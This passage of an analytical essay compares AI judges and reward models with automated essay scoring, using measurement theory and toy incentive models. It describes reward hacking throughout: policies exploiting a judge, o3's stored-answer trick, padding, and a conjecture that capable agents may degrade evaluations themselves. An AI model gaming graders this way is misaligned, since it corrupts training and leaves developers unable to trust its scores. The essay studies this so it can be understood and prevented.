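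A grader's good agreement with human readers or a reference judge in testing is weak evidence of how it will perform in use. E-rater's agreement with human readers fell sharply on essays that experts wrote to trick it. Liu and colleagues' 14B judge closely matched the reference judge on fixed answers, but a policy later learned to exploit it.

Walsh and Ivan list older scoring programs that gave extra points for repeated paragraphs or for phrases such as "on the other hand", then test whether their newer system has the same weaknesses. Like the older design, their system uses a regression to produce the final score. They built and checked it with 26,571 responses that trained people had rated.

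Unlike Page's program, a judge that works only from instructions doesn't have to be fitted to human scores, though fitting still helps. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether students' chemistry answers met each criterion of a rubric. It agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of decisions from instructions alone and on 80.7% with five graded examples. A much older kind of language model, which other researchers had trained on human marks, reached 86.8%. Anyone who wants high agreement therefore has a reason to fit the judge to human marks, but a fitted judge can learn whatever tends to accompany high marks, as Page's program did.

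Tests of a grader can also reward surface features. Chen and colleagues examined an attempt to control for length in RewardBench by requiring the preferred answer to be no longer than the rejected one. This made the shorter answer correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a program that always picked it would beat chance.

### Do Messick's two threats fit?

A rubric that ignores false statements underrepresents the construct, and a judge that gives credit just for matching the topic seems to add construct-irrelevant variance. Aich and colleagues apply these terms, which come from Messick, to faults in rubrics. Extending them to a judge's marking errors is an inference, and they fit only roughly.

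Mahmoud and colleagues classify failures by whether they arise in the marking or in the rubric, while Messick classifies them by whether the score contains something extra or lacks something important. Both of Messick's kinds of failure can arise in either the marking or the rubric, as the burn rubric shows.

| | Something irrelevant affects the score | Something important doesn't |
|---|---|---|
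| Fault in the rubric | A criterion gives points for using bullet points | No criterion covers bursting blisters |
| Fault in the marking | The judge credits "Serious burns may require hospital treatment" | The judge checks the advice to take off jewellery but not the advice to leave anything stuck to the burn |

The last cell is the most common marking error. In Mahmoud and colleagues' finer breakdown, 32.9% of undeserved credits went to answers that met only one part of a multi-part criterion, and another 16.6% went to answers that made the main claim but left out a required reason or qualification. In both cases the judge applied a narrower criterion than the written one, so the marks underrepresented the construct even where the rubric didn't. Topic matches made up 21.1%, and these fit both descriptions, since the judge gives credit for the topic without requiring the specific claim.

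The word "variance" is harder to apply, because Messick meant consistent differences between scores, and an error that raises every score equally adds none. The made-up policies that fooled Liu and colleagues' reference judge probably appeared in no answers before training and in nearly all of them by the end. The judge's weakness would not have explained many differences between scores at either point, so an audit of those differences alone could miss it.

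Messick's distinction between irrelevant easiness and irrelevant difficulty carries over better. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of decisions and wrongly withheld it in 6.8%. Both errors matter to an examiner because each is unfair to somebody. In training, undeserved credit is probably more dangerous because the policy can learn to get more of it.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

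Donald Campbell, who devised the table of traits and methods with Fiske, later studied how governments evaluate social programmes. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979), he proposed what is now known as Campbell's law: the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor.

One of his examples is a Soviet nail factory, which would make the largest nails if judged by the weight of its output and the smallest if judged by the number of items. Another is a programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to specific items and, when an outside evaluator caught them, argued that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test. Most people found this scandalous, but the same argument would be true of a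 policy in training, because the score really is its objective.

Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". Likewise, a judge could work well on ordinary answers and poorly on answers that training has shaped to score highly with it. But Campbell described his own evidence as mostly anecdotal, and his law doesn't predict whether or how quickly a measure will become corrupted. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders in training, points out that policies never exploited two of the eight biases that Wang and colleagues planted.

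The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain when rewarding a measure does harm. They consider paying teachers according to pupils' scores on a basic-skills test when nobody can measure how well the teachers encourage higher-level thinking. If the payments draw effort away from higher-level thinking, the school should reduce them, and in some cases a fixed wage is best.

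When the teacher is indifferent to risk, their formula amounts to this:

best payment per unit of basic skills = value of that unit − value of the thinking skills it displaces

The case against rewarding the measurable task depends on the two tasks competing. Suppose a unit of basic skills and a unit of thinking skills are each worth 1. If each extra unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of thinking skills, the best payment for a unit of basic skills is 0.5. If teaching basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, so that each unit adds half a unit of thinking skills, the best payment is 1.5.

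Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that teachers do some unrewarded teaching. A language model likewise has abilities before the rubric training starts, and it may keep them if the training doesn't displace them. A fixed wage for teachers has no direct equivalent in training, since a policy would learn nothing from equal rewards for all answers. The nearest equivalent is to train the policy less strongly, by stopping earlier or penalizing drift more, though Liu and colleagues found that no drift penalty they tried prevented the hacking.

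### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI training. They assume that quality has more aspects than the grader covers, and that the policy divides a fixed amount of effort among them. They prove that a policy influenced by the grader never puts more effort into the uncovered aspects than would be ideal, and generally puts in less. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of training, not a bug that developers can fix.

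A small example shows what the proof does and doesn't establish. Suppose completeness and accuracy matter equally, each with a true weight of 1, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is half and half. The grader rewards only completeness, with a weight of 0.8, and the policy's behaviour reflects the grader's weights and the true weights equally. Its effective weights are then

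completeness: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9

accuracy: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

If quality grows with the square root of effort, the score-maximizing effort on each criterion is proportional to its squared weight, so completeness gets 0.81/(0.81 + 0.25), or 76% of the effort. Total quality is then 1.36, compared with 1.41 for the ideal split.

The theorem compares the trained policy with this ideal, not with the policy before training. A policy can fall short of the ideal and still be much better than it was, so hacking can be "inevitable" in Wang and Huang's sense even when training improves every aspect of an answer.

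Wang and Huang also propose predicting the distortion with an index, the effective weight divided by the true weight. Here it is 0.9 for completeness and 0.5 for accuracy, which correctly ranks accuracy as the more neglected. But they also claim that any aspect with an index below 1 gets too little effort. That is false here, because completeness gets 76% of the effort when it should get 50%. With a fixed budget, whether an aspect gets too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others.

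### When surface features are cheap

The fixed budget is a questionable assumption for a language model, which can often write a longer answer instead of choosing what to leave out. An invented model without a budget shows how much depends on cost. Let q be the quality of an answer and s the amount of some surface feature, such as padding:

score = q + 0.2 × s

cost = q²/2 + c × s²/2

The writer chooses q and s to maximize the score minus the cost. An extra unit of quality adds 1 to the score and q to the cost, so the best choice is q = 1. An extra unit of surface adds 0.2 to the score and c × s to the cost, so the best choice is s = 0.2/c.

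| | c = 1 | c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 1 |
| Amount of surface feature | 0.2 | 20 |
| Points from the surface feature | 0.04 | 4 |
| Score | 1.04 | 5 |

The grader and the quality of the answer are the same in both columns. When surface features take a lot of effort to produce, nearly all of the score comes from quality, and a check would find little wrong with the grader. Surface features account for four-fifths of the score when they take a hundredth of that effort. BABEL reduced the effort of producing impressive-looking sentences, and coaching schools reduce it for students.

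The answer gets worse only if quality and the surface feature compete for effort or the surface feature does harm. Suppose they compete, so that each makes the other slightly harder to produce, adding 0.01 × q × s to the total effort. Quality then falls slightly when c is 1, to 0.998, but seriously when c is 0.01, to 0.81. If instead each unit of surface does 0.01 of harm to the reader, the answer's net worth falls by about the same amounts, to 0.998 and 0.80.

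Even without harm or competition, effort spent on surface features may be wasted. Holmstrom and Milgrom note in a footnote that when people can manipulate a measure, the best incentive balances this waste against the extra real work. In the invented model, if surface features are worthless and all effort spent on them is wasted, the best reward strength is 1/(1 + 0.04/c). That is 0.96 of full strength when c is 1 and 0.2 when c is 0.01.

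For a policy, "cost" has to mean how hard it is for training to make a feature more common, including any penalty for drift, rather than dislike of the work. This may also explain bias substitution, since a length penalty makes length harder to increase but leaves other surface features easy to increase.

In the model, exams and training also differ. If every student could add surface features with equally little effort, all their scores would rise by 4 and the ranking would still reflect quality. The exam becomes unfair when only some students have had coaching. Training has no such protection, because what matters is what the policy learns to write. If it learns to produce 20 units of padding, it will pad its answers for every user.

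### An answer or a person

Universities use a GRE score to predict how well a person will write later, but a reward applies to a single answer. Messick's theory allows for judging either a person or a piece of work. He wrote that a score can describe the quality of artistic products, and he observed that people use a student's portfolio to judge the student as well as the work.

The difference affects what counts as cheating. A student who recites a memorised sample answer about burns has given good advice, but the examiner learns little about whether the student understands burns. Someone with a scalded hand doesn't care whether a chatbot memorised its answer, as long as the answer is right for their burn. Memorised text is therefore a greater threat to an exam than to a reward. The difference shrinks when a developer uses scores to decide whether to release a model, because the developer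 needs to know how the model will answer new questions. Kane called this inference generalization.

Exams also change what people learn, an effect language testers call washback. Messick (1996), in *Validity and Washback in Language Testing*, linked it to American reformers' hope that better assessments would improve teaching. Washback is a side effect of most exams, but a reward's only purpose is to change the learner. The dispute over whether consequences belong to validity is therefore less abstract for rewards, since a reward that makes the policy worse has failed.

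*Checking the Checkers* reports a judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies. Higher benchmark accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee greater usefulness in training. This supports Cizek's view, against Messick's, that the meaning and the use of a score need separate evidence.

### Attempts and feedback

A GRE examinee gets a few attempts, pays for each and learns little about why an essay got its score. Gunjal and colleagues' policy would produce about 320,000 scored answers in one pass through its medical questions. If a trick appears by accident in one answer in a thousand, an examinee will probably never find it, while the policy will produce it about 320 times and may be rewarded each time.

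Edgenuity's pupils were closer to the policy's position, since the Simmons family needed only one bad grade to guess the rule. Thousands of people taking the Pearson test also share what they learn through coaches and videos, so together they slowly search for whatever the scoring program rewards. Their search differs from the policy's in speed and scale, and a student can learn the rule from someone else without making any attempts.

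### Does the writer know?

A student who memorises a list of keywords usually knows that the list isn't an answer, but reward hacking can happen without that knowledge. Appeals to honesty and threats of punishment, which may deter a student, have no effect on an algorithm that only compares scores.

The contrast is weaker for models that can recognise a shortcut. When METR questioned o3, it could recognise that its trick with the stored answer was unwanted, but this doesn't show that it had considered this while working. A model that reasons about how a grader works could also work out a weakness rather than stumble on it, much as Perelman's group designed BABEL from ETS's published features, and the number of attempts would then matter less.

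Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will go beyond exploiting gaps in an evaluation and degrade the evaluation itself. They call this the Campbell regime. They offer only a partial formal analysis, and their main theorem does not imply the conjecture.

### Graders that respond to meaning

Critics of essay-scoring programs could often predict the programs' failures from their design. For example, a program that ignores word order can't detect a scrambled argument. Newer AI graders take word order into account. In Walsh and Ivan's system, repeating a response lowered its score, and random spelling errors lowered scores sharply only once the text became unreadable. Altering half of the characters cut the average score from 3.11 to 1.70. These results are consistent with a grader that responds to content as long as the text is readable.

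So BABEL is a poor guide to how today's judges fail. Fluent answers that are slightly wrong, like the overstated claims that Chen and colleagues' judges often missed, may be a better one. Length also remains a problem. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of chatbot answers, it correctly identified 70% of those labelled too brief but only 14% of those labelled too long. That result comes from 100 artificial conversations, but it suggests that a judge can interpret an answer well and still fail to detect padding.

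### Running the experiment again

A developer can restart a policy from the same point and change only the reward, as Wang and colleagues did with their control run. This is the best reason to expect clearer answers about AI graders than researchers in educational testing ever got about essay-scoring programs. An examiner can't return a coached student to the state they were in before the coaching. Experiments that assign people at random are also hard to run. Campbell, who wanted governments to use them for social programmes, described how people refuse to take part or drop out, and how administrators resist admitting people by lottery.

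Researchers often have too little computing power to use it fully, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues trained each of their policies only once.

Developers can also inspect the policy. Mahmoud and colleagues' warning sign uses the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own answers, and an examiner can't get the equivalent from a student. The grader, however, can be easier to inspect in essay scoring. Anyone with Page's formula could see that it gave a bonus for exclamation marks, but the numbers inside a reward model aren't labelled by feature.

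Wang and Huang are therefore too optimistic when they write that developers can calculate a reward model's weight on each aspect of quality by automatic differentiation, a standard way of computing how an output responds to an input. A reward model's input is text, so a developer who wants to calculate the weight on factual accuracy first has to find what represents accuracy inside the model. Fein and colleagues did this fairly well for length but had much more trouble with agreement. A developer who rents a judge from another company may not be able to look inside it at all.

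### Borrowed statistics

Researchers have begun to evaluate AI judges with the statistics used in testing to describe how dependable scores are. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that some of these statistics measure the wrong thing. When an AI judge grades answers against a checklist, the answers correspond to examinees, the checklist to the test and the judge to the scorer. The statistics describe differences between examinees, but the developer wants to know about the scorer. With only one judge and one set of instructions, the data contain no differences between scorers to analyse.

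Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist and known correct marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked them, and 180 of the results were usable. The model made mistakes on 4.72% of the items.

One of the statistics is KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a test rank the examinees. For K items it is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) ÷ variance of the total scores)

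where p is the share of answers that meet an item. On average, Zhu's answers met an item about 55% of the time, and their correct totals had a standard deviation of 2.16. That gives roughly 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or 0.52. The judge's marks also gave 0.52.

That calculation doesn't use the judge's accuracy. If the answers had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 1.7, even perfect marks would have given only 0.16. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with the same error rate got anything from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed. The two figures of 0.52 match so closely partly by luck, because the same number of errors scattered at random would have lowered the judge's figure to about 0.47.

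The other two statistics concern pass marks. The dependability index compares how far answers' true scores are from the pass mark with how far their observed scores are from it. Livingston–Lewis accuracy treats the checklist as a sample from a longer list and estimates how often the pass-or-fail result would be the same on the whole list. The results below use a pass mark of five items.

| | Judge's marks | Perfect marks |
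|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail decisions that were correct | 93% | 100% |
| KR-20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Dependability index | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The judge beats a perfect scorer on two of the three statistics. Zhu stresses that the statistics are sound, and that an examiner who wants to know whether another ten items would pass the same students should use Livingston–Lewis. But it is a mistake to treat the result as a property of the judge. In Zhu's view, Choi and colleagues come close to this mistake when they treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge, because reliability also depends on how much the graded samples differ.

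The experiment used only one judge and answers that repeated the same sentences, so the error rate may be lower than on real answers. The argument about what the statistics measure doesn't depend on that rate.

Developers can still borrow from testing if they vary the scorer, for instance by rewording the judge's instructions many times and measuring how much the marks change. This shows how sensitive the judge is to wording, but finding its errors requires comparing its marks with ones known to be correct. In Zhu's data, the judge gave credit for 10.4% of absent items and withheld it for only 0.1% of present ones. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite first.
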